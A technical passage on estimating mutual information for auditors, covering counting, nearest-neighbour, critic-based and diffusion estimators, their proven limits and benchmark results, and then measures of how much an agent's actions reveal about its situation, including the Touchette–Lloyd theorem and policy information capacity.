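For two unrelated ten-valued variables, this formula gives an average estimate of 0.58 bits at 100 samples, 0.058 at 1,000 and 0.006 at 10,000. The formula leaves out smaller terms that matter when the cells are nearly empty, so the actual average at 100 samples is about 0.69 bits. An auditor who treated 0.69 bits as the true value would report a substantial leak where there is none.

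For two yes-or-no variables, the bias is only 0.007 bits at 100 samples, so counting works well. It stops working when the output has too many possible values. A string of 20 yes-or-no answers has over a million possible patterns. If all of them are equally common, a million records are too few, because the plug-in estimate for an unrelated, evenly split attribute would still average more than 0.6 bits out of a possible 1.

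The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the auditor can correct for it by doubling the estimate from the whole sample and subtracting the average estimate from halves of the sample. In the ten-valued example with 1,000 samples, that is 2 × 0.058 − 0.117, or about 0. The correction is reliable only if most of the cells that can occur contain several samples.

Continuous variables have to be divided into bins before their values can be counted. Wide bins lose information, while narrow ones increase the bias. With 10,000 samples, ten bins per variable give a bias of about 0.006 bits, but 100 bins give about 0.7 bits. If the bins are so narrow that no two of the N samples share one, the estimate is log₂ N regardless of the data.

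### Nearest neighbours

For continuous variables with few dimensions, the KSG estimator avoids bins. The physicists Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger introduced it in 2004. For each sample, the algorithm finds the k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is either their distance in X or their distance in Y, whichever is larger. It then counts how many other samples are closer than this neighbour in X alone (n_x) and in Y alone (n_y). The estimate is

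I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)] nats

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm except for very small numbers, so each sample contributes roughly ln(kN / (n_x n_y)). Suppose N is 1,000 and k is 3, so kN is 3,000. If X and Y were independent, a sample with 3 neighbours close in both variables would have about 55 close in each one alone. Since 55 × 55 is about 3,000, the contribution would be about 0. If instead 20 samples are close in X and 20 in Y, the contribution is about ln(3,000/400), which is 2.0 nats or 2.9 bits.

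The method assumes that the density is roughly constant within each neighbourhood, which requires close neighbours, and in many dimensions samples don't have any. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, put the number of samples needed well above (A/a)^K, where A is the range of the data, a is the size of the smallest feature in the density and K is the total number of dimensions. If the smallest feature is a tenth of the range, (A/a)^K is 100 for two dimensions and 10 billion for ten.

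Unlike counting, KSG usually underestimates mutual information when the sample is too small. On data with 500 dimensions per variable and a true value of 4 bits, Abdelaleem and colleagues got KSG estimates between 1 and 2.8 bits, depending on k and the sample size. A smaller k keeps the neighbourhoods small but makes the estimate noisier. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest average error at k = 1.

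### Trained critics

Images and network activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A popular approach for such data is to train a neural network, called a critic, to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, in which each x comes with the y of some other sample. The critic gives every pair a score T(x,y). MINE, short for Mutual Information Neural Estimation, trains it to maximise

average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

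MINE's expression is a lower bound on the mutual information when its averages are exact. Multiplying the independent distribution p(x)p(y) by e^T and rescaling the result to sum to 1 gives a new distribution, R. The mutual information equals MINE's expression plus the KL divergence from the joint distribution to R, which is never negative. The bound is exact when T is the pointwise mutual information plus any constant.

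For the 90% reliable copy of a fair bit, an imperfect critic that scores 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch gives 0.9 − ln(0.5e + 0.5), which is 0.280 nats or 0.40 bits. The best critic gives the true value, 0.531 bits.

NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, removes the logarithm and maximises

average of T over real pairs − average of e^(T−1) over shuffled pairs

For the same crude critic, this gives only 0.31 bits, but the average over fresh samples is a valid lower bound. MINE lacks this property because it subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, and that logarithm tends to be too low.

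Both methods have trouble estimating the average of e^T, because a few rare shuffled pairs with very high scores can make up most of it. If a sample misses those pairs, the estimate of mutual information is too high, and the next sample may give a very different one. A large critic can also memorise the training pairs, so that the estimate on those pairs keeps climbing while the estimate on held-out pairs collapses.

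InfoNCE is steadier. It takes a batch of K real pairs and compares each x's score with its own partner to its average score with all K candidates:

average over i of ln [ e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ) ) ]

The estimate cannot exceed log K, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. The sum in the denominator includes the true partner's own term, and the other terms are positive, so the denominator is at least 1/K times the numerator and the ratio is at most K. To measure 20 bits, an auditor would need batches of more than a million pairs, and each batch would require about a trillion scores.

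### The limit on guarantees

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a similar limit for every estimator that gives a high-confidence lower bound. Suppose a procedure takes N samples and returns a number B that, whatever the distribution of X and Y, does not exceed the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Then, for any distribution and any N of at least 50, B is no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. For a million samples, this limit is 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits, even if the true mutual information is thousands of bits.

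The proof relies on rare events that the sample misses. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of never occurring in N samples. The proof starts with a simpler task, guaranteeing that the KL divergence D(P‖Q) is large when P is known and Q is available only through N samples. Let Q′ be the distribution in which each draw has a 1/N chance of coming from P and otherwise comes from Q. Every outcome has at least 1/N of the probability under Q′ that it has under P, so D(P‖Q′) is at most ln N. But at least a quarter of the time, none of the N samples from Q′ come from P, and they look exactly like samples from Q. If a procedure returned more than ln N on over 4% of samples from Q, it would also do so on over 1% of samples from Q′, where that answer would be wrong, and this would break its guarantee.

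The proof for mutual information uses the fact that I(X;Y) is at most H(X), and the rare event is a repeated value. Suppose X has very many possible values. McAllester and Stratos keep the kN² most common ones, for some constant k, and spread the rest of the probability evenly over another kN² values. In N samples from either distribution, the same rare value almost never appears twice, so samples from the two distributions show the same pattern of repeats. But the altered distribution has only 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), which is 2 ln N plus a constant. With k = 34 the constant is 4.2, which is rounded up to 5 in the theorem. The result extends to continuous variables because their mutual information is the limit of the values obtained by dividing their ranges into ever finer cells.

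An auditor who measures leakage about a yes-or-no attribute will never come near this limit, but it matters for large secrets. Without assumptions about the distribution, an auditor would need at least 350 million samples to guarantee that an output reveals all 64 bits of a key.

There are several ways around the limit, each with a drawback. For example, an auditor who generates the keys at random already knows that H(X) is 64 bits. A model that predicts the key from the output then gives an upper bound on H(X|Y), and subtracting this bound from 64 bits gives a true lower bound on the mutual information, as with the probes in a later section. This method works only for variables whose distribution the auditor controls.

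Another approach is to assume a form for the dependence. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, use flexible networks to learn the distributions of X and Y separately and convert each variable to ranks. They then fit the dependence between the ranks with a mixture of simple Gaussian-based models, choosing the number of components by how well the mixture predicts held-out data. This method needs less data than an unrestricted network, but its accuracy depends on how well the assumed form matches the true dependence.

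Another option is to measure a quantity other than mutual information. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) replaces the KL divergence with a measure of how far probability must move to turn the independent distribution into the joint one. This measure depends on the chosen distance between data points, so it is not in bits and changes when the data's units do. The remaining option, used by the next two methods, is to give up the guarantee.

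### Difference of entropies

McAllester and Stratos propose training one model to predict X on its own and another to predict X from Y. The estimate is the first model's cross-entropy minus the second's. The method suits text in particular because language models already produce the necessary probabilities.

Each cross-entropy is too high by the KL divergence between the truth and the model, so

estimate = I(X;Y) + marginal model's excess − conditional model's excess

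The estimate is too high if the marginal model is worse than the conditional model, and too low if the conditional model is worse. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound, and improving only one of the models can make it less accurate. Each model's cross-entropy is easy to measure, though, because it is an average. If a model's loss never exceeds 20 bits, 10,000 fresh samples determine its cross-entropy to within 0.27 bits with 95% confidence.

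McAllester and Stratos tested the method on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables. When the true value was 106.3 nats, it gave 104.2, while MINE gave 34.6 and InfoNCE stopped at 4.85, the logarithm of its batch size. The test was favourable because they tuned every estimator's settings towards the known answer and the models suited the simple data.

Their results on text give a better idea of the size of the errors. They estimated 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. When they shuffled the pairs, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Since mutual information cannot be negative, these estimates were off by at least that much. An error of 2 or 3 bits is small compared with 120, but it would make the method useless for measuring a leak of 0.1 bits.

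### Diffusion-based methods

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. At each noise level, it learns the score, the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. MINDE, short for Mutual Information Neural Diffusion Estimation, compares the score for X with and without knowledge of Y:

I(X;Y) ≈ ½ ∫ g(t)² · average of ‖score given y − score alone‖² dt

The integral runs over the noise levels t, and g(t) is the rate at which noise enters. If Y carries no information about X, knowing Y doesn't help remove the noise, so the two scores match and the estimate is 0. Another version learns the scores of X and Y jointly. InfoBridge, a related method, compares the drifts of two random processes, one that starts from real pairs and one that starts from pairs in which X and Y are independent. Its formula is exact if the learned drifts are exact.

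These methods have no built-in ceiling, but they need a lot of data and computing because they have to learn the whole distribution of X, including the parts unrelated to Y. MINDE also starts from slightly noisy data, which loses fine detail. Foresti and colleagues show that for two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹, which share about 10 nats, even a trace of noise removes much of the information. With too few samples, the error can be very large. On the 500-dimensional data with a true value of 4 bits, Abdelaleem and colleagues got 131 bits from the conditional version of MINDE and 412 from the joint version.

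### How the estimators compare

Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators on data with known mutual information. They built some of the data by applying one-to-one transformations to simple distributions, which changes the shape of the data but not the mutual information. For the rest, they drew a class label at random and picked two real images from that class. The mutual information between the two images then equals the entropy of the label, provided that the class can be determined from every image.

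The following estimates, in nats, are averages of ten runs on correlated Gaussian variables with 100,000 training samples:

| Dimensions of each variable | True value | KSG | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | MINDE (conditional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.38 | 6.66 | 5.71 | 5.95 | 7.81 |
| 16 | 32 | 8.14 | 9.81 | 6.05 | 6.24 | 31.00 |
| 64 | 128 | 4.95 | 9.51 | 5.84 | 6.24 | 99.58 |

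On these data MINDE is the obvious choice for large values. With smaller samples the picture changes. The next table uses four dimensions and a true value of 8 nats throughout:

| Training samples | KSG | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | MINDE (conditional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.35 | 6.22 | 5.05 | 5.09 | 360.22 |
| 1,000 | 5.16 | 6.71 | 5.71 | 5.80 | 28.90 |
| 10,000 | 6.55 | 6.76 | 5.72 | 5.94 | 8.12 |
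| 100,000 | 7.38 | 6.66 | 5.71 | 5.95 | 7.81 |

The InfoNCE estimate barely changes between 10,000 and 100,000 samples, although it is 2 nats too low. An estimate that stops changing as the sample size grows may have reached the estimator's upper limit.

An estimator's accuracy also depends on the distribution of the data, even when the true mutual information stays the same. When Foresti and colleagues converted each coordinate of the 64-dimensional Gaussian data to a uniform distribution, the mutual information was still 128 nats, but MINDE's estimate fell from 99.58 to 50.08. Success on Gaussian data is therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work on other distributions.

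Most of the methods were less accurate on data with rare events. In one test, both variables take the same fixed value in some fraction of cases and share a varying message in the rest. With a true value of 5 nats and 10,000 samples, MINE's error was 2.06 nats and KSG's was 1.84, compared with 0.30 and 0.83 on Gaussian data. A system that usually behaves one way and occasionally does something revealing has a similar structure, so an auditor can expect larger errors there.

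On images, accuracy depended heavily on compressing the data first. Given the raw pixels of handwritten digits, MINE had an error of 0.40 nats on a true value of 2.3. When a trained network had reduced colour photographs to 16 numbers each, KSG was accurate to 0.01 nats and MINE to 0.02, while conditional MINDE's errors ranged from 0.07 to 0.23. The error of WKL, another nearest-neighbour estimator, equalled the true value in every setting, as it would for an estimator that always returns zero. With 512 numbers per image, KSG was too slow to finish and MINDE broke down numerically, but the critics stayed within 0.05 nats.

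Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every case. For an audit, their results favour KSG when the variables have few dimensions or compress well, critics when high-dimensional variables share only a few bits, and diffusion when the variables share a lot of information and data is plentiful. A low estimate after compression may mean only that the compressing network discarded the information the auditor was looking for.

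### High-dimensional data with simple structure

Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a protocol for data that has many dimensions but whose dependence involves only a few. They pair an estimator such as InfoNCE with a critic that reduces each variable to a short list of numbers and then compares the two lists.

To avoid overfitting, the protocol tracks the estimate on held-out data throughout training and finds where it peaks. It reports the estimate on the training data at that point, because the held-out value tends to be too low. It then divides the sample into 2 separate parts, then 3, and so on up to 10, repeats the estimate on each part, and plots the average for each division against the number of parts. If the points lie on a straight line, the protocol extends the line to zero parts, which corresponds to an infinite sample. If they curve too much, it returns no estimate. The protocol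 also lengthens the critic's list of numbers until the estimate stops rising.

In one test, fixed random networks turned ten hidden numbers per variable into 500, and the true mutual information was 4 bits. The protocol gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples and 3.7 ± 0.1 from 16,384. The first estimate is surprisingly accurate for so few samples of 500-dimensional data. The second is three error bars below the true value, so the error bars reflect the scatter between estimates but not all of the bias. With 100 hidden numbers instead of ten, the protocol recovered only part of the 4 bits, even from about 100,000 samples.

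A test with handwritten digits is closer to a real audit. One variable was an image of a digit, randomly rotated and resized, and the other was a different image of the same digit with noise added. Each image had 784 pixels, but the two shared only the identity of the digit. For ten equally likely digits, that is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. From 16,384 pairs, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. The true value may be slightly below 3.3, since heavy noise can make a digit unreadable. With fewer than about 4,000 pairs, the estimates were too low.

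The checks do not catch every failure. On a set of spiral-shaped data with a true value of 1.02 nats, a small critic with 16 units per layer gave 0.69 ± 0.04 and passed the test for a straight line. A critic with 256 units per layer gave 0.99 ± 0.05. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied the protocol to a different estimator with 256 samples, they got 1.14 ± 0.15 bits, although the true value was 4 bits. This estimate also passed the test, even though the fitted line ran visibly above the points from the smallest parts.

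### A procedure for auditors

Whatever the estimator, an auditor can take the following steps before trusting its output.

1. Shuffle one variable and repeat the entire procedure, including any training. Shuffling destroys the dependence, so whatever the estimator still reports is an error. In the ten-valued example with 100 samples, most shuffled estimates would fall between about 0.5 and 0.85 bits, so a value of 0.75 from the real data would be no evidence of a leak. If the real value exceeds all of 99 shuffled ones, the chance of that happening without any dependence is 1%. For conditional mutual information, the auditor should shuffle only among samples with the same value of Z. If samples come in related groups, such as several from one user, the auditor should move whole groups together.

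2. Repeat the estimate on halves, quarters and smaller parts of the sample. A counting estimate that falls as the sample grows, or a KSG estimate that rises, has not settled, and the trend gives an idea of how far it has to go. For InfoNCE, the auditor should also increase the batch size, because more data alone will not reveal the ceiling.

3. Test the estimator on synthetic data with a known answer. These data should match the real data in sample size, number of dimensions and general shape, and the known value should be near the amount that would cause concern. The pairing of real images by class label works for other kinds of data too. If the worry is a rare disclosure, the auditor should plant one at the rate that matters. An estimator that cannot find a planted leak of 0.1 bits cannot support a claim that the system leaks less than that.

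4. Compare two estimators that work in different ways, such as KSG on compressed data and a critic on the full data. A large disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two methods can miss the same rare event.

5. Report an interval. The scatter between separate parts of the sample is a reasonable basis for one. The usual bootstrap, which draws samples repeatedly with replacement, is risky because the duplicates can look like dependence. The interval should be at least wide enough to cover the errors on the synthetic data, because scatter alone says nothing about a bias that every part shares.

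To take an invented example, an auditor could usefully report an estimate of 0.21 ± 0.04 bits from InfoNCE on 16,000 pairs with batches of 512, and one of 0.19 bits from KSG after compression to 16 dimensions. The auditor would also report that the largest of 99 estimates on shuffled data was 0.03 bits, and that a planted dependence of 0.20 bits was estimated at 0.17 bits. A reader could then conclude that the leak is real and probably close to 0.2 bits.

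## Measuring what an agent's actions reveal about the situation it faces

The mutual information between the state S and the action A, I(S;A), measures how much an agent's actions reveal about the situation it is in. It is zero when the agent does the same thing in every situation and highest when it takes a different action in each. An auditor can use it to find out how strongly an agent's behaviour depends on its circumstances, or how much someone who sees only its actions could learn about the people it deals with.

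### Calculating I(S;A) from a log

The auditor needs a log that records the state and the action for each decision. If there are few states and actions, the plug-in estimator from the previous section is enough. Suppose there are four equally likely states, each with its own correct action. The agent takes the correct action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. All four actions are equally common overall, so H(A) is 2 bits. Once the state is known, there are 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether the agent errs. In the 10% of cases where it does, there are another log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits about which wrong action it takes. H(A|S) is therefore 0.469 + 0.158 = 0.627 bits, and I(S;A) is 1.37 of a possible 2 bits.

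With 1,000 independent decisions, the bias of this estimate is under 0.01 bits. But successive decisions are rarely independent, because an agent often stays in similar states for many steps, so 1,000 decisions may be equivalent to only a few dozen independent ones. The shuffling check should therefore move each episode as a unit.

If the auditor can read the policy's own probabilities, there is no need to estimate them by counting. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, average the following quantity over the state-action pairs that the agent visits:

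log π(a|s) − log p(a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and p(a) is how common the action is overall. In the four-state example, the quantity is 1.85 bits for a correct action and −2.91 bits for a wrong one, and the average is again 1.37 bits. The auditor should calculate p(a) from the same log, because using action frequencies from an earlier stage of training makes the average too high by the KL divergence of the old frequencies from the current ones.

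Averaging the same quantity within one state measures how far the agent's behaviour there departs from its usual behaviour. Wu and Sims mapped these values for agents trained to cross small grids with a penalty for high I(S;A). With a strong penalty, the values were close to zero in most cells but stayed high near holes and along the edge of a cliff, where a wrong step loses a lot of reward. Such a map can show that an agent ignores almost every state but reacts strongly to a few.

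The result also depends on how the auditor weights the states. *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011) reports an example from a simulated river crossing. For the same policy, the mutual information between the agent's position and its action was 0.86 bits when all positions were weighted equally and 1.07 bits when they were weighted by how often the agent visited them.

Counting fails when the states are so detailed that none occurs twice, just as it does with bins that are too narrow. Even random actions then appear to reveal as much about the state as they possibly could. This is a problem for language-model agents, whose state is a long text. The auditor can group the texts by the attribute of concern, or test how well an observer can match outputs to inputs. *RAGEN-2* (2026) uses the matching test to check whether an agent's written reasoning still depends on the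 problem it was given. The observer picks which of 64 inputs produced a piece of reasoning, and a blind guess is right 1.56% of the time. Fano's inequality converts the success rate into a lower bound on the mutual information. If the inputs are equally likely and half the guesses are right, the reasoning carries at least 2.0 of a possible 6 bits about the input.

A log of ordinary use can also show a dependence between action and state that the agent did not produce. If an agent takes one action all morning and another all afternoon, and the state happens to change at noon, the mutual information computed from the log is 1 bit even though the agent ignores the state.

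### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Sometimes an auditor can see what an agent brought about but not what it did. If a room could have been at any temperature an hour ago and is now at exactly 20 degrees, something probably measured the temperature and responded to it. But a narrow range of outcomes doesn't always require information. Opening all the windows brings a room to the outdoor temperature without anyone measuring it.

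A theorem by Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, separates the two cases. Let X be the starting state, A the action and Y the state that results. A blind policy chooses A without regard to X, either by always taking the same action or by choosing at random, so I(X;A) is zero. A sighted policy lets A depend on X. (Control engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control.) The entropy reduction, ΔH, is H(X) − H(Y). The theorem is

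ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

where ΔH_blind is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of reduction beyond that requires at least one bit of information about the starting state.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, an earlier paper, derived the result from the conservation of entropy in physics. The 2004 proof needs only the rules of conditional entropy:

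1. Consider only the cases in which the agent takes a particular action, a. The starting state in these cases has the distribution p(x|a). The environment responds just as it would to a blind policy that always takes a and starts from that distribution. So H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) is at most ΔH_blind.

2. This holds for every action, so it also holds on average: H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ ΔH_blind.

3. Learning the action cannot, on average, increase the uncertainty about the result, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Therefore H(X|A) − H(Y) ≤ ΔH_blind.

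4. Adding I(X;A), which is H(X) − H(X|A), to both sides gives the theorem.

The proof assumes a single step, finitely many states and actions, and a result that depends only on X, A and independent chance. The last assumption is the easiest to violate. Suppose X is a fair coin, and Y is 0 if the agent's action matches a second fair coin and 1 if it doesn't. An agent that sees only the second coin can make Y always 0. It reduces the entropy by 1 bit with no information about X, although no blind policy can reduce it at all. The first step of the proof fails here because the second coin affects both the action and the result independently of X. The auditor therefore has to include in the starting state everything the agent can observe that affects the result. For a series of actions, Touchette and Lloyd give a version in which every term is conditional on the record of earlier actions.

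The bound is sometimes exact. In one of Touchette and Lloyd's examples, the state is a single bit, which the agent can leave alone or flip. Without a sensor reading, neither action can reduce the entropy, so ΔH_blind is zero. The agent flips the bit whenever its sensor reads 1. If the bit starts out fair and the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the bit ends up as 0 in 90% of cases. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469, a reduction of 0.531 bits, which equals the information the sensor reading gives about the bit's initial value. If the bit starts at 1 only 20% of the time, the reading gives 0.358 bits of information, but the entropy falls by 0.253.

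### The five-bit string game

*Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the theorem, illustrates it with a game. A computer draws one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it drew. The player tries to make the entropy of the output as low as possible.

A blind player can do no better than to enter the same string every time, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, when the computer draws either 00000 or 11111. The output is never 11111, and each of the other 30 strings keeps its probability of 1/32. The output entropy is (2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5 ≈ 4.94 bits, barely less than the initial 5 bits.

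Now suppose the player sees the first k bits of the computer's string and enters them followed by ones. This guess is right for 2^k of the 32 strings. If k < 5, the output is 00000 with probability (2^k + 1)/32, and 31 − 2^k other strings still have probability 1/32 each. The player's entry reveals the k bits seen, so I(X;A) = k.

| Bits seen | Chance of a match | Output entropy | Entropy reduction | Information the theorem proves |
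|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column subtracts ΔH_blind, which is 1 bit in this game, from the entropy reduction. A blind player who always enters 11111 only merges two outcomes, 11111 and 00000, into one. This lowers the entropy by the uncertainty about which of the two the computer drew, multiplied by the probability that it drew either. The decrease is at most 1 bit, reached when the computer draws only those two strings, each half the time. Entering another string merges a different pair, entering 00000 changes nothing, and choosing at random does no better than the best single entry. A reduction of 5 bits therefore means that the player had at least 4 bits of information.

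The baseline to subtract is the largest entropy reduction a blind player can achieve under any distribution of strings. Subtracting only 0.06 bits, the best a blind player can do when all 32 strings are equally likely, would prove that the player has at least 4.94 bits of information. That is true here, but the same reasoning fails in other games. *Proof Explained* changes the rules so that a wrong entry produces a random string other than 00000. Suppose the computer draws one of only two strings, each half the time. A player who sees the string always matches it, reducing the entropy by 1 bit with 1 bit of information. The best blind player is wrong half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48, a reduction of −2.48. Subtracting that figure would imply that the sighted player has at least 3.48 bits of information, when the player has only 1. The correct baseline for the changed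 game is 0, which a blind player achieves when the computer always draws the same string.

The theorem often proves that an agent has only a small part of the information it actually has, as with the player who sees four bits. An auditor who can choose the starting distribution can sometimes prove more. In the original game, if the computer draws only strings that end in 1, this player always wins. The entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, which proves that the player has at least 3 bits of information. But if an environment has an action that resets everything to one state, a blind policy can remove all the entropy, so the theorem can't prove that any agent there has information.

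The converse of the theorem is false, since information does not guarantee success. Suppose a player sees the whole string and always enters its bitwise opposite, such as 10011 for 01100. The entry reveals all 5 bits but never matches, so the output entropy stays at 5 bits and the player does worse than a blind one. To reduce entropy, an agent also has to choose actions that suit the environment's dynamics, and I(X;A) does not measure whether it does. The next section calculates a separate quantity, which is how much a whole policy reveals about those dynamics.

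### The least information a task requires

Entropy reduction is only a rough stand-in for success. A player who turned every string into 10110 would reduce the entropy as much as one who turned every string into 00000, even if only the second output won a prize. The theorem cannot be repaired by simply replacing entropy reduction with expected reward. Its baseline allows any starting distribution, and from a known starting state a blind policy can simply take the best action. (Delvenne and Sandberg did extend the analysis to convex cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).)

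Relevant information, a measure that Daniel Polani and colleagues introduced in 2006, deals with reward directly. It is the smallest I(S;A) of any policy whose average reward is at least u:

relevant information = min I(S;A) over policies with average reward ≥ u

The usual way to calculate it is to minimise I(S;A) − β × average reward, where β sets how much information a unit of reward is worth. If U(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, the best policy has the form

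π(a|s) ∝ p(a) e^(βU(s,a))

The frequencies p(a) depend on the policy, so the algorithm starts with a guess for them, calculates the policy, updates the frequencies and repeats until neither changes. In tasks with several steps, it also has to update U, because the value of an action depends on what the agent does next. Raising β gives policies that get more reward and use more information.

In the four-state example, suppose a correct action earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With β = 3.3, the formula gives the agent that is right 90% of the time, so no policy can be that accurate with less than 1.37 bits. An accuracy of 25% needs no information, 50% needs 0.21 bits, and 100% needs 2 bits. Going from 90% to 100% takes three times as much additional information as going from 25% to 50%.

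The gap between an agent's I(S;A) and the relevant information can be more useful to an auditor than either figure alone. Suppose each correct action has two equally good versions, and the agent uses one for men and the other for women. If the state includes the customer's sex and half the customers are women, I(S;A) rises from 1.37 to 2.37 bits, while the reward and the relevant information stay the same. The extra bit shows that the agent's behaviour depends on something the task doesn't require.

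*Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information* (2014) points out that mutual information is symmetric, so relevant information is also the least information about the state that the agent's actions must contain. Anyone who watches an agent perform at that level can therefore learn at least that much, on average, about the situation it faces.

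The minimum is hard to find when actions affect which states come next. Van Dijk and Polani's river crossing is a grid of 680 cells with land paths, paths of lily pads and open water. At each step the agent jumps north-east, east or south-east, so I(S;A) cannot exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The agent loses 1 point per step, or 10 in the water. Half of all jumps from lily pads miss the intended cell, so the agent must choose each one carefully, while on land several jumps are often equally good.

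The original method, which treats all cells as equally likely, produced the policy with 1.07 bits. Weighting cells by how often the agent visits them lowered this to 1.04 bits. Van Dijk and Polani then also penalized each action for the information the agent would need later in the journey. The resulting policy took the northern land path whenever possible and needed 0.78 bits, with no loss of reward. The earlier "minimum" of 1.04 bits was therefore a third too high. Even 0.78 bits may not be the true minimum, since the method can settle on a solution that is only locally best. An auditor who uses such a figure as the minimum may underestimate how much more information an agent uses than it needs.

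People also seem to limit how much information their actions carry about the situation. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) had 200 people learn which of three keys to press for each of several images. Their choices leaned towards the keys they used most often overall, as the factor p(a) in the formula predicts, and I(S;A) fell when they had less time to respond. Wu and Sims found that artificial agents with weak penalties on information, and so high I(S;A), earned more reward in the end, but their performance dropped further when the hazards on the grid moved. A low I(S;A) can therefore indicate either a robust policy or a careless one.

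### Policy information capacity

Another measure relates the agent's parameters, rather than its actions, to its results. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, wanted to predict how hard a task would be for reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, without training any. They defined policy information capacity, or PIC, as the mutual information between a policy's parameters Θ and its return R, the total reward in an episode:

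I(R;Θ) = H(R) − H(R|Θ)

PIC is high when different random policies get different returns but each policy gets about the same return every time. Furuta and colleagues reasoned that a learner can then easily tell better policies from worse ones. But PIC can also be high when every policy fails, as long as their returns differ and are repeatable. A variant, POIC, replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable that is more likely to be "yes" the closer the return is to the best possible.

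To estimate either quantity, Furuta and colleagues drew random parameters, ran each untrained policy many times and compared the spread of all the returns with the spread for each policy. They first tried this on a toy task that needed one, two or three correct steps, using 1,000 policies and 1,000 episodes per policy. PIC fell from 0.087 to 0.064 to 0.050 nats as the number of steps increased, and the random policies' average score also fell.

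They then tested 12 standard control tasks, using 56 network designs with 1,000 sets of parameters each and 1,000 episodes per set, or 56 million episodes per task. For comparison, they measured how well a range of learning algorithms did on each task. POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with the algorithms' scores. PIC had a correlation of 0.40 with the scores of random policies and a weaker one with the algorithms' scores.

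The paper's estimator of PIC is seriously biased. It sorts the returns into 100,000 bins but has only 1,000 episodes for each policy. Suppose returns are spread evenly over the bins whatever the policy, so the true PIC is zero. The estimate of H(R) would be close to log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, while the estimate of H(R|Θ) could not exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The estimated PIC would therefore be more than 6 bits. POIC avoids this problem because it needs no bins.

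In later tests, both measures ranked some tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, used simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, because the correct order was already known. An arm with two joints is harder to control than an arm with one, and a task is harder to learn if the agent gets feedback only for reaching the target and not for getting closer. PIC rated the two-joint arm as easier, and POIC rated the tasks with sparse feedback as easier. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that the measures fail because they rely on random policies, which rarely find a solution when good parameters are scarce. Furuta and colleagues had themselves named the dependence on the distribution of random parameters as the main limitation.

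PIC and POIC describe a task together with a way of drawing random policies, so neither measures a trained agent, whose parameters are fixed. To find out how much a particular agent responds to its situation, an auditor would measure I(S;A).

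## Calculating what an optimal policy reveals about its environment

If a delivery robot always takes the fastest route and it turns left at a junction, an observer can infer that the left turn is faster. Anyone who knows that an agent is good at its task can use its behaviour as evidence about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) proved in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that a complete optimal policy for an environment with n states and m actions reveals exactly n log₂ m bits about that environment.

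This quantity differs from I(S;A). An agent that takes the same action in every state has an I(S;A) of zero, but its policy can still reveal a lot about the environment, because a different policy would have been best in other environments.

### The setting

At each step, the agent observes which of the n states it is in and takes one of the m actions. The environment then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state s and the action a. An environment X is the complete list of these transition probabilities. Each of the nm combinations of state and action has n probabilities that add up to 1, so n − 1 of them can vary freely. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions therefore has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters.

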